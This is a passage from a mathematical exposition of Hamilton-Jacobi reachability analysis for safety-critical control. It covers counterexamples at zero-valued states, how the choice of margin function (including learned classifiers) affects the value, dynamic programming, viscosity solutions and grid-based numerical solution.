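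4. For each control signal, J varies continuously with the plan. The highest J that any control signal can obtain against a plan may drop suddenly in a limit but can't jump up, and a function of this kind reaches its minimum on a compact set. So a best plan exists, and it keeps J at or below v(x) for every control signal.
5. To turn the plan back into a strategy, the disturbance picks at each moment an input that produces the planned velocity. If several would do, a fixed rule picks one of them, so the same past always leads to the same input and the strategy doesn't look ahead.

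Since v(x) ≤ 0, every trajectory under this strategy has J ≤ 0 and is therefore in F.

### A disturbance with only two moves

Hirsch and colleagues give two counterexamples to earlier theorems, both built on the dynamics

ẋ₁ = u + w, ẋ₂ = 1

The coordinate x₂ increases by one each second. If the state starts at (0, −10) and the game lasts ten seconds, the state can be at the origin only at the final moment, and only if x₁ is exactly zero then.

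In one of them, the controller must avoid the origin. The control u can be anything from −1 to 1, but the disturbance w can only be −1 or +1. The margin is ℓ = 1 − exp(−|x|²), which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else.

The disturbance can bring the state arbitrarily close to the origin. For any ε > 0, it can push left whenever x₁ reaches ε and right whenever x₁ reaches −ε. The control is never stronger than the disturbance, so x₁ stays between −ε and ε, and the final margin is at most 1 − exp(−ε²). This bound shrinks to zero with ε, and the margin is never negative, so v = 0 at the starting state.

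But the controller can always miss the origin. Whatever strategy the disturbance has chosen, the controller first works out the response to the constant signal u = 0. Since w is always −1 or +1, this response must make x₁ nonzero at some time s. If x₁ is positive at s, the controller plays u = 0 until s and u = 1 afterward. Up to s the disturbance responds as before, because it can't react to a change that hasn't happened yet. After s, the velocity u + w is 0 or 2, so x₁ can't return to zero. If x₁ is negative at s, the controller plays u = −1 afterward instead.

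The starting state is therefore safe even though its value is zero. The origin also has value zero, but a state there has already failed, so a value of zero doesn't determine whether a state is safe.

According to Theorem 2 of Mitchell and colleagues, which covers obstacle avoidance with a closed obstacle and compact input sets, a state is unsafe exactly when its value is at most zero. The theorem therefore wrongly classifies (0, −10) as unsafe. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the controller can escape from a state with v ≤ 0. Against any disturbance strategy, the controller then escapes by some margin ε > 0. By the definition of the value, some strategy keeps the margin below ε. But this is a new strategy, and the controller may escape it by a smaller margin, so there is no contradiction. In the counterexample, the controller escapes every strategy, but its margins have no positive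 lower bound.

If the disturbance could also use the values between −1 and 1, it would play w = −u, keep x₁ at exactly zero and hit the origin. The theorem would then hold for this state. With only the values −1 and 1, the available velocities for each u are two separate points, which do not form a convex set.

### A target the controller can approach but not touch

In the other counterexample, u and w can each take any value from −1 to 1, so convexity holds. The origin is now a target that the controller must reach. The score is the highest value that exp(−|x|²) − 1 takes along the trajectory. This function is zero at the origin and negative everywhere else.

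The controller can get arbitrarily close to the target. It knows the disturbance's strategy, so it can divide the ten seconds into short steps of length h and, in each step, cancel the average push the disturbance made in the step before. Only the control in the first step and the disturbance in the last step remain uncancelled, so x₁ ends within 2h of zero. The value at (0, −10) is therefore zero.

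The disturbance can still prevent a hit. It observes which way the controller pushes at the start, then pushes the same way at full strength for the rest of the game. Suppose the controller's average push over the first tenth of a second is to the right, or zero, and the disturbance pushes right throughout. The control causes no net leftward movement in x₁ during that first tenth, and can move it left by at most 9.9 in the remaining 9.9 seconds. The disturbance moves x₁ right by 10 over the whole game, so x₁ ends at 0.1 or more. The controller can shrink the miss by reversing sooner, but can't eliminate it. In the formal version, the observation interval shrinks towards zero, so the disturbance uses only what the controller did immediately after the start.

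Fisac and colleagues assume that targets are closed sets. With the signs converted, their Proposition 2 implies that the controller can win from every state with a value of at least zero when the disturbance is the player who reacts. That includes (0, −10), from which the controller can't win, although it can get arbitrarily close to the target. Classifying this losing state as winning is a more worrying error than the one in the theorem of Mitchell and colleagues, which only classified a safe state as unsafe. If the target were an open disc around the origin, however small, the value would be positive and the controller could enter the disc.

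### The reacting player wins ties

In the theorem of Hirsch and colleagues, the disturbance reacts to the controller and wins whenever the value is exactly zero. They attribute the different treatment of obstacles and targets to this advantage. The same advantage explains why a state with V = 0 can be unsafe even when failure is defined as ℓ < 0 and all the input sets are convex. In the previous section's game ẋ = u + w, where the state had to stay at 0, the disturbance won by copying the controller. With ℓ = −|x|, the value at 0 is zero, because the controller can keep the state within any ε > 0 of its starting point.

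If the controller is the player who reacts, it wins when the value is exactly zero, and the set of velocities it can produce must be convex. Margellos and Lygeros worked this out for their reach-avoid games seven years before the general theorem. The 2009 version of *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* goes directly from "the infimum is at most zero" to "some strategy achieves at most zero". According to the 2019 *Remarks and Errata*, the published version's argument for this step fixes a tolerance ε before choosing the strategy, although the right ε depends on the strategy.

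*Remarks and Errata* repairs the proof by assuming that, for each state and disturbance input, the velocities available to the controller form a compact and convex set. If a sequence of strategies has tolerances that shrink to zero, its trajectories then converge to one the controller can produce. Alternatively, the controller can use *relaxed controls*, which allow mixtures of inputs and so include the limit of infinitely fast switching. *Remarks and Errata* also points out that the 2005 paper by Mitchell and colleagues lacks the convexity condition. The two-move counterexample shows that this omission affects the theorem as well as its proof.

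One can also avoid the problem by changing what counts as a win. *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018) counts a state as controllable if, for every ε > 0 and every time T, the controller has a strategy that keeps the system within an ε-enlargement of the permitted set until T. The strategy can depend on ε, so a best strategy doesn't have to exist. However, the controller may need a different strategy for each ε and each T, and none of them has to keep the system strictly inside the permitted set.

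### Does any of this matter in practice?

Hirsch and colleagues write that these issues "should not be of immediate concern to the practitioner". The easy proofs earlier in this discussion support that view, because they don't need convexity or closed sets to establish the winner wherever the value is positive or negative. Only states with a value of exactly zero are in doubt, and in both counterexamples those states form a line segment in the plane, which has no area.

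A computer can rarely identify such states. Mitchell and colleagues compared their numerical solution of the two-aircraft problem with about 240,000 points known to lie on the true boundary. The average error was under 3 per cent of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell, and their method can err in either direction. An engineer who wants a guarantee therefore needs to treat a state as safe only if its computed value exceeds a buffer that covers the numerical error, which also excludes the states whose true value is zero. For the braking car, a buffer of 0.1 means stopping ten centimetres earlier.

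The buffer excludes few safe states only if few of them have values near zero, which isn't guaranteed. The point that drifts towards a closed failure set gets arbitrarily close to it but never reaches it, so every starting position x > 0 has an infinite-horizon value of zero. Any positive buffer would reject all of these states, although none of them leads to failure. Over a horizon of T seconds, the value is xe⁻ᵀ, which is positive but falls below any fixed buffer once T is long enough.

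## How much depends on the choice of margin function?

Many margin functions encode the same failure set. For the braking car, the distance to the wall in metres, the same distance in centimetres and the cube of the distance are all negative past the wall and positive in front of it. Switching between such margins changes the size of V but almost never its sign.

Two margins for the same failure set can't give values of opposite sign, because a positive value means some policy avoids failure and a negative value means none does. But one value can be zero where the other is positive. Suppose a point moves right forever and never reaches a failure state. The constant margin 1 gives V = 1. The margin e⁻ˣ is also positive everywhere, but it approaches zero as the point moves right, so V = 0. Over a finite horizon, the level set theorem of Hirsch and colleagues rules out this disagreement for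 every score that meets its conditions.

### Signed distance

The usual margin is the signed distance s(x), the distance from x to the boundary of the failure set F, counted as negative inside F. Its values at any two states x and y differ by at most the distance between them, so |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ |x − y|. A function with this property is *Lipschitz* with constant 1. With constant L, the bound is L|x − y|.

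To see why, suppose x and y are both outside F, and z is the point of F nearest to y. The route from x to z through y has length |x − y| + s(y), and the distance from x to F can't be longer, so s(x) ≤ |x − y| + s(y). Swapping x and y gives the other half of the inequality, and the same argument works when both are inside. If x is outside and y is inside, the line between them crosses the boundary at some point b. Then s(x) is at most |x − b| and −s(y) is at most |b − y|, so s(x) − s(y) ≤ |x − b| + |b − y| = |x − y|.

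This property is useful when a computer checks the margin only at intervals. A drone that flies at most 10 metres per second and checks every tenth of a second can lose at most one metre of margin between checks. Fisac and colleagues use signed distance to show that a Lipschitz margin exists for any closed set. Some methods also need the margin to be bounded. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) bounds it by *clipping* the signed distance at a maximum and a minimum.

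### Several hazards at once

If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are margins for two hazards, min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) is negative when at least one of them is negative, so under this margin either hazard alone is a failure. The maximum is negative only when both are negative, so failure requires both hazards at the same moment.

Bui, Monckton and Chen (2025), in *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs*, combine three conditions in this way. An attacking drone fails if a defender catches it outside its target, or if it hits an obstacle. With positive meaning safe for the attacker, which reverses the paper's sign, the margin is

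ℓ = min( max(distance between the drones − capture radius, depth inside the target), distance to the nearest obstacle )

where the depth is negative outside the target. Suppose the capture radius is 2 metres, the drones are 1.5 metres apart and the nearest obstacle is 10 metres away. If the attacker is still 3 metres short of the target, the maximum is −0.5 and so is ℓ, which means the defender has caught it. If it is already 1 metre inside the target, ℓ is 1.

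A combined margin has the right sign but isn't always a true distance. Suppose failure means being both left of zero and below zero. At a point 3 metres to the right and 4 metres up, the combined margin is the larger of the two distances, 4, but the point is 5 metres from the failure set.

The designer must take the minimum of the margins before solving the game, because taking the minimum of the separate values afterwards can give the wrong answer. Suppose a road forks, with one hazard on the left branch and another on the right. A car can avoid either hazard by taking the other branch, so both separate values are positive, and so is their minimum. But no route avoids both hazards, so the value computed from min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) is negative.

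### Rescaling the margin

Let h be a continuous, strictly increasing function with h(0) = 0. Replacing the margin function ℓ with h(ℓ) changes the value function from V to h(V) wherever V is finite.

1. An increasing function preserves order, so the smaller of h(a) and h(b) is h applied to the smaller of a and b. The same goes for the larger.
2. An infinite collection of numbers may have only an infimum m. Since every number is at least m, every image under h is at least h(m). Some of the numbers come arbitrarily close to m, and because h is continuous, their images come arbitrarily close to h(m). So h(m) is the infimum of the images. Suprema work the same way.
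3. The margin doesn't enter the dynamics, so each pair of policies produces the same run as before. We can therefore move h outwards past the infimum over times, the infimum over disturbance policies and the supremum over control policies, which leaves h(V).

Since h(V) has the same sign as V, the safe set stays the same. The ranking of control policies by the margin they guarantee also stays the same.

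For the car that is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the values become:

| Margin | V on the dry road | V on the wet road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d, in metres | 5 | −3.3 |
| 100d, in centimetres | 500 | −333 |
| d³ | 125 | −37 |
| tanh(d/10), which stays between −1 and 1 | 0.46 | −0.32 |

The same rule applies to a test problem in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), where a vehicle must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.5 metres. The margin is p² + q² − 0.5², where p and q are measured from the disc's centre. This equals s² + s, where s is the signed distance, and it increases over the whole range of s (from −0.5 at the centre upwards). A guaranteed closest approach of 1 metre therefore gives a value of 2, and one of 0.1 metres gives 0.11.

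The proof fails if the method takes averages. Suppose the next margin is 3 or −2 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. Halving all positive margins gives another allowed h, but it changes the average to −0.25, so a state that looked safe now looks unsafe. Discounting, which many learning methods use, also breaks the invariance because it forms weighted sums of margins.

### A margin with only two values

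The simplest margin is +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it. With this margin, V is +1 at states from which some policy always avoids failure, and −1 at all others. This classification is exact even at states where a continuous margin would make V zero, but only because it restates the definition of safety.

*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-valued value function, with 1 for failure and 0 for safety. Such a function doesn't show how close a safe state is to danger. For the car at 20 metres per second on the dry road, the two-valued V is +1 at 1,000 metres from the wall, still +1 at 25 metres, and −1 at 24.9 metres. With the margin in metres, V falls steadily over the same distances, from 975 to 0 and then to −0.1.

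The two-valued V is also flat away from the jump, so the Hamiltonian there is the same for every control. Every action that keeps the car in the safe set gets the same score. In a doomed state, braking and accelerating both score −1, so maximising V doesn't favour braking before the crash.

### Metres and degrees

Suppose a robot must stay clear of a wall and must not tilt too far. Policy A guarantees 0.5 metres of clearance and 20 degrees of tilt to spare, while policy B guarantees 2 metres and 1 degree. If the margin is the smaller of the two numbers, B scores higher, with 1 against A's 0.5. If clearance is measured in centimetres instead, A scores higher, with 20 against B's 1. Both policies are safe under either choice, but the units determine which one the controller uses. The invariance result doesn't apply because the change of units rescales one hazard and not the other.

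Engineers who search for inputs that make a system fail call this the *scale problem*. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) gives the example of a formula that combines an engine's revolutions per minute with a car's speed, where one signal can mask the other. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) that such a combined score has no direct physical interpretation, and they suggest dividing each quantity by a known operating range to remove the units.

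Scaling a margin by its largest possible value changes what "closer to failure" means, as *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) points out. A margin of 10 metres out of a possible 100 is larger in metres than one of 8 out of a possible 20, but proportionally smaller.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, scale the margins of a humanoid robot that must not fall over. With their signs reversed, the margin is the smaller of

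(height − 0.2)/(0.65 − 0.2) and (45° − tilt)/45°

where the height is that of the robot's base in metres, and 0.65 is its height when standing. Both terms are 1 when the robot stands upright and 0 at the limit. Sinking to 0.29 metres therefore counts the same as tilting by 36 degrees, a trade-off that follows from the designers' choice of limits and not from physics.

For a task with flying balls, the margin function includes a contact term that is −1 if a ball hits the robot and +1 otherwise. This term stays at +1 until a ball hits, so a separate distance term provides warning by falling from 1 to 0 as a ball approaches.

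### What the size of V means

V is the largest margin that the controller can guarantee to maintain in the worst case, in the units of ℓ. If ℓ is rescaled by an unknown increasing function, we can still tell which of two states is safer, but we can't say that a value of 10 is twice as safe as a value of 5.

States with the same V can have different times to failure. On a wet road, a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and a car 5 metres away at 10 metres per second both have a value of about −3.3. Under full braking, the first hits the wall after 2.3 seconds and the second after 0.6. Both hit it at about 6.3 metres per second, because in this model the impact speed depends only on how much stopping distance is missing. Similarly, the time available before braking can differ between states with the same positive value. With V = 5, a driver at 20 metres per second can wait a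 quarter of a second, and a driver at 2 metres per second can wait two and a half seconds.

V is also not a probability. The wet-road value is −3.3 whether the road is that slippery every other day or once in ten years, because the definition includes the limits on the disturbance but not how often it reaches them. Castellano and colleagues contrast such functions with *risk-based* ones, which estimate an expected risk between 0 and 1.

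### From budgets to labelled failures

The margin needn't be a physical distance. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define margins for agents built on language models. For a driving agent, the margin is the smallest distance to any obstacle or road boundary. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total, so V is in dollars. They also suggest using the amount by which a user's bank balance exceeds the monthly cost of living as a margin.

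The shopping example shows that the designer must also decide when the margin applies. In one test, the cart starts over its $50 budget and the agent can remove five items before checkout. If the total counted at every moment, the initial overrun would make V negative no matter what the agent removed. The test therefore scores only the total at checkout.

For some failures nobody can write down a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy study a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their method uses a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a *latent state* z and predicts how z will change. They label images as safe or failed, and train a *classifier* ℓ(z) to tell the two apart by minimising

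average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

The loss is zero once every safe image scores at least δ and every failed image at most −δ. The number δ is positive because otherwise a classifier that outputs 0 for every image would also have zero loss. The labels don't show how close a safe image is to failure, so the size of ℓ(z) isn't a physical distance.

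The choice of margin function affects how engineers set safety thresholds. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026), which learns its margin from labelled failures, compares V with a threshold that the user sets at zero or above. With a distance margin, the user could choose 10 centimetres, but a threshold of 0.1 on a classifier's scale has no such physical meaning. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a separate formula to convert a classifier's output into a failure probability, but the result can be badly wrong. With only a colour camera, the model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that then spilled rice.

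### Classifiers that saturate

A trained classifier often behaves much like the two-valued margin, jumping at the boundary and staying nearly flat elsewhere. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) computed V for a simulated car with such a margin, and all the actions they sampled received similarly high values. With a smoother margin, about half of them scored as less safe.

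They also proved that, for a discounted value function,

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max(1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f))

Here L_V and L_ℓ are the Lipschitz constants of V and ℓ, L_f bounds the factor by which one step can increase the distance between two nearby states, and γ is the discount factor. The bound requires γL_f < 1. Without such a condition, V can be much steeper than the margin. On the wet road at 20 metres per second, each extra metre per second lowers the braking car's V by about 3.3 metres, although the margin doesn't depend on speed.

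A large Lipschitz constant is harmless in itself, since changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100 and loses no information. It becomes a problem for classifiers because their output is also bounded, so a steep rise at the boundary leaves little room for variation elsewhere. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore penalise slopes that differ from a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed examples. In their car simulation, this reduced the largest single-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, without making the classification less accurate.

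### A zero in the wrong place

The rest of the training objective raises the average margin of safe examples and lowers that of failed ones. Adding a constant to the margin function ℓ changes neither the difference between these averages nor any slope, so this objective doesn't determine where the margin crosses zero. A further term penalises margins with the wrong sign.

Adding a constant c to ℓ turns V into V + c, by the same argument as for h, and this can change the sign of V. If the braking car's margin is overstated by 4 metres, the wet-road value of −3.3 becomes 0.7, and the computed safe set includes a car that can't stop. If the margin is understated by 6 metres, the dry-road value of 5 becomes −1, and the computed set leaves out a safe car.

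If the error varies from state to state but never exceeds e, the computed value is also within e of the true one, because taking maxima and minima can't increase the largest error. A buffer of e, like the one for numerical error, then restores the guarantee. For signed distances, one can often estimate e from how far the boundary is out of place. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) bounds the difference between two signed distances by the *Hausdorff distance* between the sets, the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. The bound holds at points outside both sets but can fail inside them. For example, cutting a hole of radius one centimetre from the centre of a disc of radius 10 metres gives a Hausdorff distance of one centimetre, but changes the signed distance at the centre from −10 metres to one centimetre.

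A small threshold doesn't protect against errors by a saturated classifier, because a misclassified failed state may score close to +1. Even a small patch of errors can affect many states. If the classifier labels part of a barrier as open space, the controller, which maximises the margin, can plan a route through it, and states from which it can reach the false gap may appear safe. If the classifier wrongly labels a patch as failure, safe states can appear unsafe, because the worst-case disturbance pushes the system towards that patch.

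Sometimes the observations contain too little information to put the margin function's zero in the right place. Kim and colleagues trained a robot to hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, and used an infrared camera to label the wax as overheated above 72 °C. They estimated that an infrared image removes about 80 per cent of the uncertainty about this label, and a colour image only 22 per cent. A simple classifier on colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, but its accuracy averaged over the safe and overheated classes was only 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The safety filter that relied on colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 85 per cent of trials. Shifting the margin by a constant can't correct this error, because wax just below the limit and wax just above it can look the same in a colour image.

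## How is the value function computed?

*Dynamic programming* computes V by relating the value of each state to the values of the states one step away. This avoids a search through every policy, disturbance and moment, which would be infeasible.

A run from x consists of the present margin ℓ(x) and everything that follows. Neither player can change the present margin. Once they have chosen u and w, the system is in the state f(x, u, w), and the largest margin the controller can guarantee from there is, by definition, V(f(x, u, w)). The worst margin of the whole run is the smaller of the two, so

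V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) }

This is the discrete-time *Isaacs equation*. Since V appears on both sides, we solve it by repeated substitution. We start with V₀ = ℓ, substitute it into the right-hand side to get V₁, substitute V₁ to get V₂, and so on. Vₖ is the value for a horizon of k steps.

### Five cells in a row

Suppose a system is in one of five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4, and cell 4 is the failure set. The margin is ℓ = 3.5 − x, where x is the cell number. A current pushes the system right by 1 in cell 2 and by 2 in cell 3, but doesn't push it in cells 0 and 1. The controller adds −1, 0 or 1 to this movement, and the disturbance adds 0 or 1. If the total would take the system past either end of the row, it stops in the last cell at that end.

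| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | any |
| V₀ = ℓ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| V₁ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| V₂ | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| V without the disturbance | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first round, cell 3 becomes doomed. Even if the controller plays −1, the current carries the system to cell 4. From cell 2, the controller's best move is also −1, which cancels the current, but the disturbance can then push the system into cell 3. The margin there is 0.5, so V₁(2) = 0.5.

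In the second round, cell 3 already has the value −0.5, so the same push gives cell 2 the value −0.5. Cells 0 and 1 keep their values because, from either cell, the controller can play −1 to keep the state from moving right. A third round changes no values, so V₂ is also the value for every longer horizon.

Without the disturbance, the controller can hold the system in cell 2 forever, and the value there is 1.5. Failure is unavoidable from cell 3 with or without the disturbance.

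The table also gives the controller a policy, which is to choose the action whose worst next cell has the highest value. In cell 1 that means playing −1, since playing 0 would let the disturbance push the system into cell 2.

The iteration has to stop in any system with finitely many states and inputs, because each round can only lower the values and every value is one of the finitely many margins.

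The starting point matters, because the equation has other solutions. If every cell has the value −10, the right-hand side is min{ℓ(x), −10} = −10 in every cell, so the equation holds although it marks every cell as unsafe. V is the largest solution. To see this, take any solution W and let the controller always choose the best action according to W. Then W never falls along the run, and the margin is never below W, so the controller can guarantee at least W(x). Starting from ℓ, which is at least as large as every solution, the iteration comes down to the largest one. (Discounting removes the other solutions.)

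### From steps to a differential equation

In continuous time, let V(x, t) be the smallest margin that the controller can guarantee between time t and a fixed final time T. Over a short interval of length h, the state moves by about h·f(x, u, w). If V is smooth, its value at the new state and time differs from V(x, t) by about

h(∂V/∂t + p · f(x, u, w))

where p is again the gradient of V. With both players choosing well, p · f becomes the Hamiltonian H, and the Isaacs equation becomes

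V = min{ ℓ, V + h(∂V/∂t + H) }

We can subtract V from both sides and divide the second term in the braces by h, since this doesn't affect whether the smaller of the two terms is zero. The result is a *variational inequality*:

min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H(x, p) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. Where V equals ℓ, the margin is already as low as it will get under optimal play. Where V is below ℓ, the margin has yet to reach its lowest point, so ∂V/∂t + H must be zero, which means that V stays constant along a run on which both players play optimally.

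If the margin and the dynamics don't depend on time, there is a shorter version. Having more time left can only lower V, so ∂V/∂t ≥ 0. Where V < ℓ, we have ∂V/∂t = −H, so H can't be positive. Where V = ℓ, V stays equal to ℓ for the rest of the horizon, so ∂V/∂t = 0 and H can't be negative. One equation covers both cases:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

Mitchell and colleagues use this form, which we can call the *clamped equation* because it prevents V from rising as the horizon gets longer. The variational inequality is more general, and Hirsch and colleagues use it for constraints that change over time, such as avoiding a moving obstacle.

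### Checking the braking car

For the braking car, the distance d changes at the rate −v and the speed v at the rate −(u − w), where the braking u is at most a and the cancelled braking w is at most δ. The proposed solution was

V = d − v²/(2(a − δ))

Its slope is 1 in the d direction and −v/(a − δ) in the v direction, so

p · f = −v + v(u − w)/(a − δ)

The controller maximises this with u = a and the disturbance minimises it with w = δ, which gives H = −v + v = 0. V doesn't depend on time, so ∂V/∂t = 0 too. The other term, ℓ − V, is the stopping distance, which is never negative. The smaller of the two terms is therefore zero, as the variational inequality requires.

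But V − 5 passes the same test. Subtracting 5 changes no slopes, so H is still zero, and the gap between ℓ and the function grows by 5. As in the row of cells, the equation without a time variable has too many solutions, and the final condition V(x, T) = ℓ(x) removes the false ones.

With a finite horizon, let τ = T − t be the time remaining. Until the car has had time to stop, the solution is

V = d − vτ + (a − δ)τ²/2

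For the car on the wet road, 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second with a − δ = 6, this gives V = 30 for τ = 0, 13 for one second, 2 for two seconds and −3 for three. At 3.3 seconds the car stops and H reaches zero, and V stays at −3.3 for every longer horizon.

### Solutions with kinks

The derivation assumed that V is smooth, but V often has kinks. Suppose a disturbance can move a point left or right at up to 1 metre per second, the controller has no effect, and the margin is 1 − x². With time τ remaining, the disturbance can push the point outwards by τ, so V = 1 − (|x| + τ)². The margin is smooth, but V has a sharp peak at x = 0, where pushing left and pushing right reduce the margin equally. V has no slope there, so the differential equation has no meaning at that point.

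One might accept any function that satisfies the equation wherever it has slopes. This lets in false solutions. Take the same moving point, but make the margin 1 everywhere, so that no state is a failure and V = 1. The Hamiltonian is H = −|p|. Now consider

W = min{ 1, 1 + |x| − τ }

W equals 1 when no time remains. Where |x| < τ, ∂W/∂t = 1 and the slope in x is 1 or −1, so ∂W/∂t + H = 1 − 1 = 0. W is constant elsewhere, so it satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks. But with two seconds left, W is −1 at x = 0, which would mean that failure is unavoidable from that state, even though this example has no failures.

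A *viscosity solution* also has to pass a test at the kinks. The test uses a smooth function φ that touches V at the point in question, and evaluates the clamped equation with the slopes of φ in place of those of V:

- If φ touches V from below, then ∂φ/∂t + min{0, H} must be at most 0.
- If φ touches V from above, it must be at least 0.

Where V is smooth, φ must have the same slopes as V at the point where they touch, so the two conditions together reduce to the original equation. W has a valley at x = 0, where φ = 1 − τ touches it from below. Since φ is flat in x, H = 0. Its time derivative ∂φ/∂t is 1, so the sum is 1, which is greater than 0, and W fails the condition for functions that touch from below.

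The peak in 1 − (|x| + τ)² passes the test. No smooth function can touch a peak from below, so only those that touch it from above need checking. Any such function φ has ∂φ/∂t = 2τ and a slope in x between −2τ and 2τ at the peak, so the sum is never negative.

Peaks arise where the disturbance has two equally good ways to reduce the margin, and valleys arise where the controller has two equally good ways to preserve it, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. W has a valley even though the controller has no choices.

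The name "viscosity solution" comes from another method of selecting the right solution, which adds a small smoothing term, similar to viscosity in a fluid, and shrinks it to zero. Hirsch and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions on the dynamics, the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution of the variational inequality that satisfies the correct final condition.

### Letting the disturbance stop the clock

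Without the clamp, the equation ∂V/∂t + H = 0 describes a game in which only the final margin counts. Suppose the model of the wet-road car lets full braking continue into reverse, and the horizon is five seconds. The unclamped solution is 30 − 20·5 + 3·5² = 5, which looks safe even though the car drove 3.3 metres past the wall before backing out.

Mitchell and colleagues justify the clamp with the freezing mentioned earlier, which they model as an extra input for the disturbance, a number s between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics:

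ẋ = s · f(x, u, w)

The system moves normally when s = 1 and freezes when s = 0. In this new game, the players compete only over the final margin. The disturbance minimizes p · f, so it sets s = 1 when p · f is negative and s = 0 when it is positive. This replaces H with min{0, H}, so the new game's equation is the clamped equation.

It remains to show that the new game has the same winner as the old one.

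1. Suppose the disturbance can force the system into the failure set at some moment in the original game. In the new game it plays the same way and freezes the system on arrival. The system is then still in the failure set at the final time.
2. Suppose instead that the controller can keep the system out of the failure set throughout the original game. Slowing or freezing the system changes when it reaches the states along its path, but can't take it to any others. None of those states is a failure, so the final state isn't one either.

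The second half of the proof contains the gap at exactly zero that the two-move counterexample exposed.

The same researchers had tried other ways to keep V from rising. One method applied the clamp only inside the failure set, which could make V discontinuous and hard to compute accurately. Another solved the unclamped equation and then took a minimum over time. This turned out to be unsound for some nonconvex problems because it allows the controller a different policy for each moment. A controller might be able to avoid an obstacle at one second or at two seconds, but not at both times in the same run.

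Isaacs solved such games by tracing optimal paths backwards from the edge of the target set, which works where the value is smooth. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions in the early 1980s. In 1984, Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved that the values of differential games with running and final costs are viscosity solutions of the corresponding equations. E. N. Barron and Hitoshi Ishii treated costs that depend on the worst moment in 1989, for problems with a single player. John Lygeros proved the one-player version of the clamped equation in 2004. Mitchell and colleagues published the two-player version in 2005, using the freezing input to reduce the game to one that Evans and Souganidis had covered.

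### Solving the equation on a grid

Few problems have a formula like the car's, so engineers usually solve the equation numerically. The standard tools are *level set methods*, which Stanley Osher and James Sethian introduced in 1988 to track moving fronts. They store a function on a grid and represent the front as the set where the function is zero. For safety, the front is the boundary of the unsafe region. The computation goes backwards from the final time:

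1. Lay a grid over the relevant part of the state space and store ℓ at every grid point.
2. Estimate the slopes of V at each point from its neighbours. Differences taken across a kink cause false ripples, so a *weighted essentially non-oscillatory* scheme relies more on the neighbours on the smoother side.
3. Find the best control and the worst disturbance for these slopes, and calculate H. A *Lax–Friedrichs* correction adds a little smoothing to keep the calculation stable.
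4. Replace V with V + Δt · min{0, H}, where Δt is a small time step.
5. Repeat until the steps cover the horizon or V stops changing.

The time step must be short enough that nothing travels further than about one cell per step. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) limits this distance to three quarters of a cell.

For the wet-road car with Δt = 0.01 seconds, V starts as d, so its slope is 1 in distance and 0 in speed. H is then −20, and the first step lowers V from 30 to 29.8. Repeating this step at neighbouring speeds gives V a slope of −0.01 in speed. In the second step, H = −20 + 0.01 · 6 = −19.94, and V falls to 29.6006. The exact value is 29.6012.

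Step 3 replaces a search over whole input signals with a search over present inputs, which is often trivial. In the two-aircraft game, both aircraft fly at speed 5 and turn at a rate of at most 1. The evader is the controller, with turn rate u, and the pursuer is the disturbance, with turn rate w. Let r₁ and r₂ be the pursuer's position ahead of and beside the evader, and ψ its relative heading. Then

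ṙ₁ = −5 + 5 cos ψ + u·r₂, ṙ₂ = 5 sin ψ − u·r₁, ψ̇ = w − u

The terms of p · f that contain u add up to u(p₁r₂ − p₂r₁ − p₃), and the only term with w is w·p₃. The evader therefore turns as hard as it can in the direction that makes its term positive, and the pursuer turns as hard as it can in the direction that makes p₃w negative. This gives

H = 5p₁(cos ψ − 1) + 5p₂ sin ψ + |p₁r₂ − p₂r₁ − p₃| − |p₃|

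and the computer only has to evaluate this formula at each grid point.

The boundary of the unsafe region usually falls between grid points. If V is 0.3 at one point and −0.1 at the next, interpolation places the boundary three quarters of the way from the first to the second. Interpolation works here only because V is continuous. Earlier methods computed the time until capture, which can jump at the boundary, so they couldn't locate it more precisely than one cell and needed finer grids. In three dimensions, halving the cell width multiplies the number of grid points by eight and also requires shorter time steps.

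### How accurate is the result?

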